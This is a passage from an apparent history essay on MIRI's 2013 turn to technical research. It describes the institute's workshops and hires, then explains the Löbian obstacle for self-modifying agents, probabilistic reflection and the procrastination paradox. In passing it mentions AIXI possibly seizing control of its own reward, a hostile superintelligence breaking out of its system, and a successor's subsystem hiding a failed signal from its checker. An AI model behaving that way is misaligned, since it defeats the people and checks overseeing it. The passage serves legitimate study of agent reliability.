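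MIRI argued that exposition was losing its value because the main ideas were now in print and Bostrom was finishing a book on superintelligence. Good strategic work was hard to buy because few people knew enough to do it, and newcomers could not catch up, since most of the analysis had never been written up clearly. MIRI also believed it had an advantage in Friendly AI, because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side.

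The last reason was academic "traction". Mathematicians can start on a clearly stated problem without sharing the assumptions about minds, values and timing that a strategy paper depends on, which other researchers may reject. As evidence, MIRI cited the fact that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and several other professional mathematicians had commented on a draft of its first result within hours.

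Parts of this case are weak. If newcomers could not help with strategy because nobody had written the analysis down, that was a reason to pay for more exposition, and MIRI was in effect leaving that job to Bostrom. The argument about traction is a much better response to the charge of speculation, because outsiders can check the research without first accepting the institute's view of the future. But this also limits how far their interest supports that view, since Gowers could judge the draft without having any opinion about whether AI was dangerous.

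In an October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser gave somewhat different reasons for the turn to research. Yudkowsky's was that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should gather people who could solve it and find the money. Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would do the technical work, but he had several other reasons. He expected some strategic questions to become answerable only when people tried to design a Friendly AI. One such question was how much harder a Friendly AI would be to build than one that was almost right, which he feared might be worse than an AI that ignored people altogether.

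He also thought technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and he wanted those people to think about strategy as well. He was starting a reading group on Bostrom's draft and signing up workshop participants for it. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher who had attended the April workshop, replied that he was not sure mathematicians had the best skills for the work.

### How the workshops ran

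The institute had already held a workshop in March 2010, where Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Armstrong, Salamon and about a dozen others discussed decision theory. Much of the later progress in that area came from the mailing list that grew out of the workshop, mostly from people outside the institute.

The November 2012 workshop was more of an experiment, meant to test how large a team should be and whether a week was enough to make progress on one particular problem. The staff thought a significant result unlikely. They invited only four people: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Herreshoff and Bárász, who both worked at Google. The problem was how a system that reasons with probabilities can reason about itself without running into the classical paradoxes. The four produced a result they judged to be worth one to three papers.

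MIRI invited the same four people to its April 2013 workshop, along with eight more, from Oxford, Vienna, Wisconsin, Stanford and Berkeley (MIRI 2013). The staff wanted to try as many problems on as many people as they could, so that they would quickly learn which problems people could make progress on and who was likely to contribute. The workshop lasted three weeks, though only five people could stay throughout. Later workshops lasted a week and covered only one or two subjects.

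| Dates | Place | People | Subject | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 4 | Probability and self-reference | A draft paper on truth in probabilistic logic |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 12 | Several open problems | A stronger form of the November result, a paper on cooperation between programs, and progress on the Löbian obstacle |
| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | The Löbian obstacle, and probabilities for mathematical statements | A proof that one approach fails, which Abram Demski described in a blog post |
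| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory | New test problems and partial formal versions of existing ideas |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | Agents that reason about themselves, and probabilities for mathematical statements | Progress that fed into the December reports |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | The same | Seven technical reports |

The dates and names in the table come from *Research Workshops*, a running list on MIRI's website. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group, hosted the November 2013 meeting.

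From June 2013 anybody could apply through the website to attend a workshop. By the end of the year the institute had received 227 serious applications. It considered 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop. About half of the 23 had had little or no contact with the institute before. Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems, so that newcomers could join in.

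In April MIRI expected the remaining workshops to have four to eight participants and to cost about $5,000 each. At that price, the four that followed would have cost $20,000, not much more than six weeks of the old visiting fellows programme. Muehlhauser's review of the year doesn't give the final costs, but they were probably higher, because three of the four workshops had more than eight people and the forecast may not have included staff time. He handled the arrangements for some of the workshops himself, which he later thought was a mistake.

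### Papers, return visits and hires

The research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* says the workshops and written descriptions of open problems were meant to find people worth hiring, introduce more researchers to the problems, and make progress on them. Muehlhauser judged that they had achieved all three aims. The April strategy had also mentioned progress and possible hiring, but neither document sets a numerical threshold for failure.

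As evidence of progress, he pointed to five papers and the seven reports from December. He said it felt to him, subjectively, as though the institute had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous twelve years. The comparison is plausible because the earlier public record was thin. From those years he listed a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. But he added that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those years than MIRI and all its workshops made in 2013, a claim outsiders could not check.

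Repeat attendance is better evidence that participants found the problems worthwhile than the satisfaction survey, in which first-time visitors gave the workshops a median of 8.5 out of 10, because mathematicians with jobs elsewhere don't usually give up a second week for problems they find empty. The 2013 participant lists contain 35 different names, 14 of which appear more than once. Yudkowsky attended all five workshops, Fallenstein four and Christiano three. In May 2014 MIRI held a seventh workshop with nine participants, all of whom had attended before (MIRI 2014).

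Most of the people who came back already had ties to the institute, though. Five of the fourteen were research associates there, and Yudkowsky was its founder. Another six people first came in December, so they had no chance to return that year. Almost everybody in the whole group was under 30 and had published little. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held a university post at the level of assistant professor or above. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know the related results and be better at writing for peer review.

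The workshops succeeded most clearly as a way to recruit researchers. Muehlhauser expected to hire two participants in the first half of 2014, and the institute hired two research fellows that year. One was Nate Soares, a Google employee who had taught himself the necessary mathematics from textbooks on the institute's list of recommended courses. He attended the December workshop, joined the staff in March and became executive director in 2015.

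The institute badly needed researchers. At the end of 2013, a year after the pivot, it had five full-time employees, and only Yudkowsky did research. Muehlhauser defended this ratio, arguing that administrators were easier to find than Friendly AI researchers and that they kept grant applications and event planning away from the few researchers. Research associates and workshop guests, who were not on the staff, did much of the mathematics.

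Many researchers had now heard of the problems, but they had done less work of their own on Friendly AI than he expected. The best ones often told him that the institute's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort to understand. He had also come to think that people who treated the problems as ordinary mathematics could spend all day on something closely related and produce nothing useful for Friendly AI. That weakens the case for choosing mathematics, which had rested partly on the idea that mathematicians could help whether or not they cared about AI.

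Small workshops were also meant to be cheap experiments in how to do this kind of research, which was why MIRI had preferred them to early hiring. Judging those experiments required some measure of success, but in December 2013 Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had made little progress on measuring what it cared about, because improving the administration had used up the executives' time. He had also set no deadlines for the task because it had felt too abstract, which he called a poor excuse. By then the staff were trying out a system of targets and indicators used at Intel and Google, and he had started to give himself deadlines for working out the rest of the measurement problem.

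## Turning a worry into a mathematical problem: the Löbian obstacle

In February 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky that a main question of their theory was how a program could repeatedly rewrite its own code and keep the same goal. By mid-2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had turned part of that question into mathematics in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". Yudkowsky posted a draft of about 20,000 words that June and introduced it on LessWrong in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He and Herreshoff had done the original research, then refined it with Bárász and Christiano at the November 2012 workshop, and again at the April 2013 workshop.

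In the paper, an agent is a program that takes actions to reach a goal. It tiles if it approves building a successor with the same goal and much the same design, which approves a successor like itself, and so on, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote down such an agent in the most obvious way and found that it couldn't tile, because it couldn't approve even a copy of itself. They called this the Löbian obstacle because it follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb formulated in 1955.

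### Why Yudkowsky wanted proof

The informal worry was that a goal might change a little with each rewrite. Suppose each rewrite has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of damaging the goal. The chance that the goal is still intact is then about 37 per cent after 1,000 rewrites and below one in 20,000 after 10,000. Safer rewrites would slow this decline, but the total risk would keep growing as long as each rewrite added some new risk.

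Testing does not remove that kind of risk. In the October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee for exactly what it covered. If a barrel held items that really were independent and alike, and a thousand draws had gone well, he would believe that the next had less than one chance in a thousand of failing. But a program that has just made itself much more intelligent is working in conditions its testers never sampled. He worried less about ordinary learning, in which a program picks up new facts while its algorithms stay fixed, than about changes to the algorithms, each of which he regarded as "a potentially critical failure".

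Risk doesn't add up this way with proofs. If the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, and the ten-thousandth proof is as reliable as the first. The risk comes once, in the choice of axioms. Yudkowsky wrote in June that he only wanted to stop the danger from adding up, not to feel absolutely safe. He suggested something like proof for certain kinds of rewriting in the early stages, when it all happens inside a computer chip whose states are definite enough for logic to describe.

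This is a fairly modest case for proof, and it doesn't answer Wei Dai's worry that somebody might prove a design safe using the wrong definition of safety. If a program's goal were badly worded, proving that every rewrite was faithful to that goal would preserve the bad wording.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Imagine a program that runs a simulated railway. It has the complete rules of the simulation, and nothing in it happens by chance. The program's goal, G, is that no trains collide. An action, b, is running a particular timetable, and "b → G" means "if the program runs timetable b, no trains collide".

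Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent takes an action only if its theory proves that the action achieves the goal. On the railway, an agent with theory T runs b only if T proves b → G. The rule can forbid an action but never require one, so a program that finds no proofs leaves every train in its station. This is useless but harmless, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff accept a successor that does nothing.

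Handing the railway over to a new program is also an action, so the same rule applies. The present agent, A₁, may build its successor, A₀, only if T proves that no trains will collide once A₀ is running the railway.

A₀ is worth building because it is better than A₁ at drawing up timetables. A₁ therefore cannot approve it in the simplest way, by working out every timetable A₀ will ever run and checking each one. If A₁ could do that, it would already be as good as A₀, just as somebody who could predict all of a chess champion's moves could play as well as the champion. A₁ has to establish something about all of A₀'s timetables at once, without knowing any of them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this restriction after Vernor Vinge. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, later discussed more generally how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more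 intelligent than it is.

This is easier if A₀ consists of a clever part, which invents timetables and looks for proofs, and a simple part, which checks the proofs and blocks any timetable without a valid one. In the October conversation Yudkowsky said that if the output was a proof, he didn't care what had produced it, unless it was a hostile superintelligence that could break out and wreck the rest of the system. A₁ therefore doesn't need to understand the clever part, only to read the checker's code.

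### Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem

A theory is a list of axioms with rules for deriving further sentences from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. PA can also describe proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and one can code any string of symbols as a number. The statement that a theory T proves a sentence φ then becomes the statement that some number codes a proof of φ in T, which logicians abbreviate as □φ. They write T ⊢ φ when T does prove φ, and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

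A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction, which in symbols is ¬□⊥. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list:

If T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

So the only theories of this kind that prove their own consistency are the inconsistent ones, which prove everything. Löb's theorem is about the same theories and covers every sentence φ:

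If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ itself. For example, nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Almost any mathematician would agree that if PA proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. But PA can prove that if-then sentence only if it also proves the conjecture.

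Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. A theory's statement of its own consistency, ¬□⊥, is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove ⊥.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself, namely "if T proves L, then φ". Logicians can construct such sentences in arithmetic with a method that goes back to Gödel. Kleene's recursion theorem similarly lets programmers write a program whose behaviour depends on its own description. The 2026 paper *The Self-Improvement Problem* relies on Kleene's theorem for its constructions.

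Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then φ". Now assume, working inside T, that T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then φ". T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. So T proves φ, and by the first assumption φ is true. This argument shows, inside T, that if T proves L, then φ. That statement is L, so T proves L. T then also proves that it proves L, and therefore proves φ.

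Written out, with each line a theorem of T:

1. L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), because T can prove that line 1 is a theorem and that its theorems combine in the usual way.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), by combining theorems again.
4. □L → □□L, because T can prove that whatever it proves, it also proves that it proves.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □φ → φ, the assumption.
7. □L → φ, from lines 5 and 6.
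8. L, because line 7 is what L means.
9. □L, because T can prove that line 8 is a theorem.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

Apart from the assumption and the sentence L, the argument uses only three facts about provability. First, if T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable in T (lines 2 and 9). Second, T can prove that whenever it proves both A and "if A then B", it also proves B (lines 2 and 3). Third, T can prove line 4.

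A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. In symbols, □φ → φ holds for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

### Where the agent gets stuck

A₁ has to prove that the railway is safe with A₀ in charge. Write T₀ for the theory that A₀ uses, and □₀ for "T₀ proves". The natural argument has three steps:

1. Whatever timetable b A₀ runs, □₀(b → G). A₁ can prove this by reading A₀'s checker.
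2. If □₀(b → G), then b → G.
3. So whatever timetable A₀ runs, no trains collide.

Step 2 is the hard one, because there A₁ moves from "the successor's theory proves that this timetable is safe" to "this timetable is safe", and it has to do that for every possible timetable. A₁'s theory must therefore prove that T₀ is sound, at least about timetables.

Suppose A₀ uses the same theory as A₁, so T₀ is T. Let b be a timetable that sends two express trains towards each other on a single track. If T proves step 2 for b, then by Löb's theorem T also proves that running b causes no collision, so the rule permits the program to run b. The same goes for any other timetable. A₁ can therefore approve its successor only if T proves step 2, but in that case A₁ would approve anything.

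Giving A₀ a stronger theory doesn't help. If T₀ proves everything that T proves, then any proof by A₁ that T₀ is sound would also show that T is sound, so the same problem arises.

Two consistent theories also cannot prove each other's consistency. Suppose that theory A proves B consistent and B proves A consistent. If A contained a contradiction, a finite search would find it, so B would prove that A is inconsistent. Since B also proves that A is consistent, B would be inconsistent too. All of this reasoning can be carried out in A, which also proves that B is consistent, so A proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, A is therefore inconsistent.

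The successor may still be safe. If T is sound, a copy of A₁ will never run a dangerous timetable, and an outside observer can see why. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found that in their model the naive designs could leave an agent unable to justify "even obviously safe rewrites". Other naive designs were too permissive and let the agent put off an important task for ever, with each version trusting that the next would get it done. They argued that these problems extend beyond their formalism, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014).

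### A chain of four theories

A₁ can approve a successor whose theory is weaker than its own. To see how far this goes, let T₀ be Peano arithmetic plus whatever is needed to describe the railway. T₁, T₂ and T₃ each consist of the previous theory plus axioms stating that the previous theory is sound. If T₀ is sound, all four theories are. In the table, "trusts" means "proves to be sound".

| Agent | Its theory | Theories it trusts | Strongest successor it can approve |
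|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | T₃ | T₂, T₁ and T₀ | Level 2 |
| Level 2 | T₂ | T₁ and T₀ | Level 1 |
| Level 1 | T₁ | T₀ | Level 0 |
| Level 0 | T₀ | None of the four | None of the four |

The level 3 agent reads the checker of its proposed successor and finds that it will act only on proofs in T₂. T₃ has the axiom that T₂ is sound, so every action the successor takes will be safe. The successor may build a level 1 agent, which the level 3 agent doesn't need to examine because the successor must first find a proof in T₂. The level 2 agent later approves level 1 by the same argument, and level 1 approves level 0. The level 0 agent would need a proof that T₀ or something stronger is sound, and T₀ doesn't contain one, so the rewriting stops after three successors.

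An agent that starts at a higher level still runs out of levels eventually. If it began at level 1,000 and rewrote itself once a day, it would run out in less than three years. Logicians can define levels above all the finite ones, so an agent could start at a level that lets it trust the theory at level n for every whole number n. But its successor would have to be at some particular lower level, say a million, and each later successor would be lower still. Every descending sequence of such levels is finite, however high it starts.

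Each successor is also mathematically weaker than its maker. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, and after each cut the tree grows new branches by a fixed rule. The player always wins in the end, whatever the order of the cuts. T₀ can prove this for trees of any given height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can, because it includes the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. A level 0 agent might therefore run much faster than its maker and still be unable to prove things that its maker could. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a chain in which the theories never fall below some fixed strength.

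### Premises that one could reject

The obstacle follows only for the kind of agent they described, so a critic can get off at several points.

Many people would start by dropping the rule that the agent acts only on proof, since real AI systems don't work by proof. Others, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber, have kept it. His Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program that Muehlhauser and Salamon had counted as a breakthrough in their survey, may change any part of its own code once its proof searcher has justified the change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* classes this rule as a "proof-carrying gate". Yudkowsky thought that Schmidhuber had not specified precisely enough when one program should replace another. Dropping the rule, however, may bring back some risk with every rewrite. Whether that risk would add up as badly as in the example of one chance in a thousand depends on how independent the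 failures are.

People sometimes mistake this premise for the whole problem. In a LessWrong exchange, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a critic suggested requiring a proof of safety with every proposed change. This would exclude changes that were safe but not provably safe, which the critic didn't think a great loss. Another member replied that MIRI's work had begun from this strategy, and that excluding those changes was not the difficulty. The difficulty is that the agent has no general reason to rely on proofs it hasn't seen.

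A₁ might therefore insist on seeing the proofs. If A₀ sends each timetable with its proof, A₁ can check the proof in T and conclude that the timetable is safe without running into Löb's theorem. Nik Weaver, a mathematician from outside the institute, described a version of this in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). The second agent is forbidden to act and only proves theorems for the first, which for a self-modifying machine could mean that it may not change certain parts of its code. This works better than it first appears to, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. A slow, old checker could supervise a much faster prover, although the part of the machine that makes decisions would never improve.

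One reader of Yudkowsky's June post proposed something similar, a program whose thinking and deciding parts stay fixed and which improves only by adding to its beliefs. The reader saw a difficulty, that the program's goal makes sense only in terms of its beliefs, which change. Another reader thought the aim was an agent that could examine itself and conclude that it would make better decisions as new evidence came in, and that rewriting code was not really the point. If that is right, an agent that never changes its code still meets the obstacle when it decides whether to rely on its future conclusions.

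Mathematicians who work in PA generally accept that PA is sound, for reasons that go beyond PA. An agent could likewise try to extend its theory T with the axiom that T is sound. But T can't prove this axiom, so the agent may not adopt it under the original rule. Its designers could add the axiom by hand, but the chain would last only as long as they kept adding new ones.

A more radical change is to give up one of the three facts about provability that Löb's proof uses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) does this for knowledge and belief. In the standard logics of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true (□φ → φ, with □ read as "the agent knows"). These logics also have counterparts of the three facts, so adding sentences like L makes them inconsistent. The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents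 that reason about themselves, and offers two replacement logics. This suggests that the obstacle is not just a quirk of formal proof. The standard models still work well enough in their ordinary uses, where sentences like L rarely come up.

Finally, the agent could accept high probability instead of proof. Löb's theorem concerns proof, and an agent that is 99.9 per cent confident in its successor's theory never asserts step 2 outright. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. They add that he didn't show that these agents would tile, and their own paper only sketches some basic results.

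Probability brings a different problem, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open. New information can change a probability but cannot invalidate a proof. A timetable may look 99.9 per cent safe until the agent learns that a signal has failed. If the clever part of A₀ leaves the failed signal out of its report, the checker approves a dangerous timetable. If the checker requires a proof of safety, withholding information can at worst prevent a timetable from being approved, which leaves the trains in their stations.

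### A claim that logicians can check

Safe self-modification may still be possible, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave some technical ways around the obstacle in the same paper. Their stuck agent isn't dangerous, since it keeps its goal by refusing to change. The danger would more likely come from an impatient designer who removed the rule, or from a rival program that was built without it.

Yudkowsky also admitted that solving the problem might not bring anyone closer to a Friendly AI, because whoever could build one might deal with the obstacle as a side effect of something else. He described the paper's content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but defended it with a comparison to chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, but somebody who couldn't explain how to do even that would be too confused about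 chess to build a good program. The comparison holds only if a realistic AI would approximate a proof-based agent as Deep Blue approximated perfect play, and Yudkowsky granted that he couldn't be certain it would.

The paper gave the institute a claim whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. A sceptic who could previously answer the worry about drifting goals only by saying that perhaps they wouldn't drift could now accept the derivation and name the premise to reject. The theorems were decades old and any logician could check the steps from them, which left the description of the agent open to dispute. Yudkowsky wanted people to attack that description. He pointed out that Hutter's AIXI had been useful partly because its exact definition helped critics, including himself, to say what was wrong with it, for example that it might seize control of its own reward. He said that a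 list of five important properties missing from the tiling design would justify the whole effort.

He warned readers that nobody had reviewed the draft and asked them to report errors. One reader wrote that a year earlier the institute had seemed to be stalling, spending its money on Harry Potter stories and popular books, and that it was impressive to see it finally publish technical research. This comment was about the institute's priorities and doesn't show that the reader had checked the mathematics.

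Weaver's paper, which appeared in December 2013, six months after the draft, is better evidence that outsiders could work with the problem. He argued that an agent that delegates needs general permission rather than permission for one particular action, so it has to affirm in advance every judgment that the second agent might make. He then met the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had described, that a machine about to change its own code cannot affirm the soundness even of the reasoning it already uses. He also developed his own formal system for related paradoxes about when an agent may act.

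## What the mathematics produced

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language, a limit on self-reference that resembles the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a theory had a predicate True and proved "True(⌜φ⌝) if and only if φ" for every sentence φ, where ⌜φ⌝ is the number that codes φ. The method that produces Löb's sentence L also produces a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", and the theory would then prove that the sentence is true exactly when it isn't. Logicians usually avoid the contradiction with a hierarchy of languages, each of which defines truth only for the one below. But an agent that needs to call its successor's beliefs true would run out of levels, as the chain of four theories did.

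### Probability in place of truth

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász gave up truth and tried probability. In "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", which grew out of the November 2012 workshop, a function P gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1. The language has a symbol for P, so some of the sentences are about P itself. P must be coherent, which means that it obeys three rules:

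- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any sentences φ and ψ.
- Every logical truth has probability 1.
- Every contradiction has probability 0.

They also wanted what P implies about itself to be accurate, so they added a reflection principle, which holds for all fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

For example, if P gives 0.7 to the sentence that a certain train will be late, it gives probability 1 to "P gives that sentence between 0.69 and 0.71", and to the same statement with any narrower range around 0.7. The principle does not require P to give probability 1 to the value being exactly 0.7.

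That small gap lets P avoid the liar paradox. Let G be the sentence "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, then by the reflection principle P would assign probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". But that sentence is G, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. P(G) is therefore 1, and G is false. P thus assigns probability 1 to the false statement that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1. By the reflection principle, P also assigns probability 1 to the statements that P(⌜G⌝) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and above every other fraction less than 1. All these statements are compatible if P(⌜G⌝) is below 1 by less than any positive fraction, so P is wrong about itself by an infinitely small amount.

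To prove that such a P exists, the four used a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists know from proofs that games have equilibria. In outline:

1. Take any coherent function P. Let f(P) be the set of coherent functions Q that describe P accurately, meaning that whenever P(φ) lies between a and b, Q gives probability 1 to the sentence that it does.
2. f(P) always has at least one member, because one can let the symbol in the language stand for the actual function P and read off the sentences that come out true.
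3. If two functions both describe P accurately, so does any mixture of them. The sets f(P) also behave well under limits.
4. Under these conditions Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some P is a member of its own f(P). That P describes itself accurately.

The detour through f is necessary because averaging two functions that describe themselves accurately can produce one that doesn't. Suppose one function gives a sentence probability 0.2, another gives it 0.8, and each assigns probability 1 to statements of its own value to any number of decimal places. Their equal mixture gives the sentence 0.5, but assigns probability 1 to the value being either about 0.2 or about 0.8.

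MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. That is fair, although the fixed-point argument proves only that P exists. If P gives probability 1 to the theorems of Peano arithmetic, no program can calculate it even to within 0.1, because such a program could separate the sentences that arithmetic proves from those it refutes, and no program can do this for every sentence.

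The argument doesn't single out one P either. For example, if a sentence says "this sentence has probability above one half", assigning it probability 0 or probability 1 satisfies the reflection principle. By contrast, Löb's theorem shows that a sentence asserting its own provability is provable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* is one reader's attempt to find a probabilistic counterpart of the theorem for sentences about their own probability. It came out of a workshop the reader had hosted in Seattle.

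### Why the obstacle remained

An agent about to hand the railway over to a successor wants to infer that if the successor gives a timetable a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the timetable is about 99 per cent likely to be safe. The reflection principle doesn't justify this inference, even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

Let H be the sentence "P(⌜H⌝) is below one half". If P(H) were below one half, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to H. If P(H) were above one half, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so probability 0 to H. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) is exactly one half, and P assigns probability one half to P(⌜H⌝) falling just short of one half. But if P(⌜H⌝) is one half or more, H is false, so P gives H probability 0 on that assumption. An agent using P that assumed its own probability for H was at least one half would therefore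 have to consider H impossible.

H is an artificial sentence, but there is also a general result. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a P of this kind must give probability 0 to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the reflection principle. The proof came out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein, who had hoped for the opposite. If P gave the statement even a small probability, one could update on it repeatedly and get more self-trust each time, but this is impossible when the probability is 0.

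P is also wrong about numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent and reflective P gives all its weight to nonstandard models, which are number systems that satisfy the axioms but contain extra "whole numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). This happens because P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(⌜G⌝) falls short of 1 by a positive amount smaller than one part in a million, a billion or any other ordinary number. Such an amount can exist only if some whole number is larger than all the ordinary ones. The researchers added this result to a later draft of their own paper.

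### Endless chains of theories

The tiling paper gave two ways for agents to keep approving successors indefinitely while their theories stay above a fixed strength. One uses an infinite descending sequence of theories. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gave a simpler and safer version, developed jointly with Christiano.

Number the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where the number counts the rewrites so far. ZFC is the standard axiom system for set theory, which is much stronger than PA. Each theory has the axioms of PA and one more:

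Tₙ = PA + "if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

As far as anyone knows, ZFC is consistent. If it is, PA can verify for any particular n that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. So T₀ proves T₁ consistent, T₁ proves T₂ consistent, and so on without end. Gödel's theorem allows this because no theory in the chain proves its own consistency. PA cannot prove the general statement that no n encodes such a proof, since that would amount to proving ZFC consistent.

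Fallenstein proved that T₀ and the later theories are consistent as long as ZFC is. The proof first assumes that ZFC has a contradiction and lets n be the smallest number that codes one. The extra axiom of Tₙ then has no force, so Tₙ is just PA. The theory before it is PA plus "PA is consistent", the one before that is PA plus the consistency of that theory, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove the consistency of this finite tower. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ did contain a contradiction, ZFC could verify it and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem is possible only if ZFC is inconsistent.

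Consistency is a weaker property than soundness, but it is enough for some goals, such as the railway's goal that no trains ever collide. If a timetable led to a collision, the collision would happen at some particular minute, and working through the simulation up to that minute would prove it in PA. A successor that had "proved" the timetable safe would then be using an inconsistent theory. So an agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can rely on every such proof. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal was "do not destroy the world".

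However, the method works only for goals of this kind, which a single bad event would violate. It does not cover "Every passenger gets home some day", because a passenger who is not home yet might still get home later.

The theories get weaker along the chain, but not by much. Logicians measure the strength of a theory with an ordinal, a level that can fall only finitely many times. That fact ended the earlier chain, but here it means that from some point on all the theories must have the same strength. Fallenstein suspected that they all have the strength of PA, but said there had been no time to check. The proof is in a two-page note written during the December 2013 workshop or just after it.

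The other way around the obstacle is parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named after a programming technique in which one routine works unchanged on many types of data. All the agents reason in a single theory, which has a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. An agent at level κ may rely on a successor at level κ − 1. The reasoning doesn't depend on the value of κ, so that successor may rely on one at level κ − 2 in the same way. No contradiction follows, because any proof is finite and goes down only finitely many levels, so κ can always be read as a number large enough for that proof.

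No ordinary number is big enough for all the proofs at once, though. If κ were a million, the chain would end after a million successors. The endless chain makes sense only if κ is larger than every ordinary number, which again requires a nonstandard model. The trick lets an agent keep approving successors, but an engineer would have to say how large κ is to know what the final guarantee means.

### A button that nobody presses

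Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's descending sequence was more ambitious than Fallenstein's. Each theory proved the next one sound, so the sequence would have covered every kind of goal. The theories are consistent but, as Fallenstein's note says, unsound, meaning they prove some false statements. Every sequence of this type turned out to have the same fault. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky explained why with a story about a button and credited the theorem to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong.

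Some agent must press a button, and any day will do. A different agent is in charge each day. The agent on day n uses theory Tₙ, which proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

Consider Monday's agent. Its theory contains the following argument:

1. Tuesday's agent will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If it leaves the button alone, it has proved that a later agent will press.
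3. Tuesday's theory is sound, so in that case a later agent really will press.
4. Either way, somebody will press the button after Monday.

Monday's agent has now proved that a later agent will press the button, so it does nothing. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday, and so does every agent after it. The button is never pressed, yet every one of these theories proves that it will be, so they are all unsound. The statement "the button is pressed on some day" could hold only in a number system with extra days after all the ordinary ones. This is why, in the theorem, theories that form such a sequence can have only nonstandard models.

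The problem can arise even when an agent has a good reason to wait, for example because its successor will be cleverer and would do the job better. The fault is in step 3, where each agent is confident that the job will get done only because the next agent is, and no agent needs any other grounds. The more permissive of the naive designs that Fallenstein and Soares studied had this fault.

A deadline removes the paradox. If the button has to be pressed by day ten, the agent on day ten can't leave the task to a later agent, and if the button is still unpressed when that day ends, the goal has failed. Fallenstein's sequence can handle goals of this kind. But the designer has to choose the deadline, and for a goal such as human flourishing there may be no date after which the outcome stops mattering.

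### Programs that cooperate by proof

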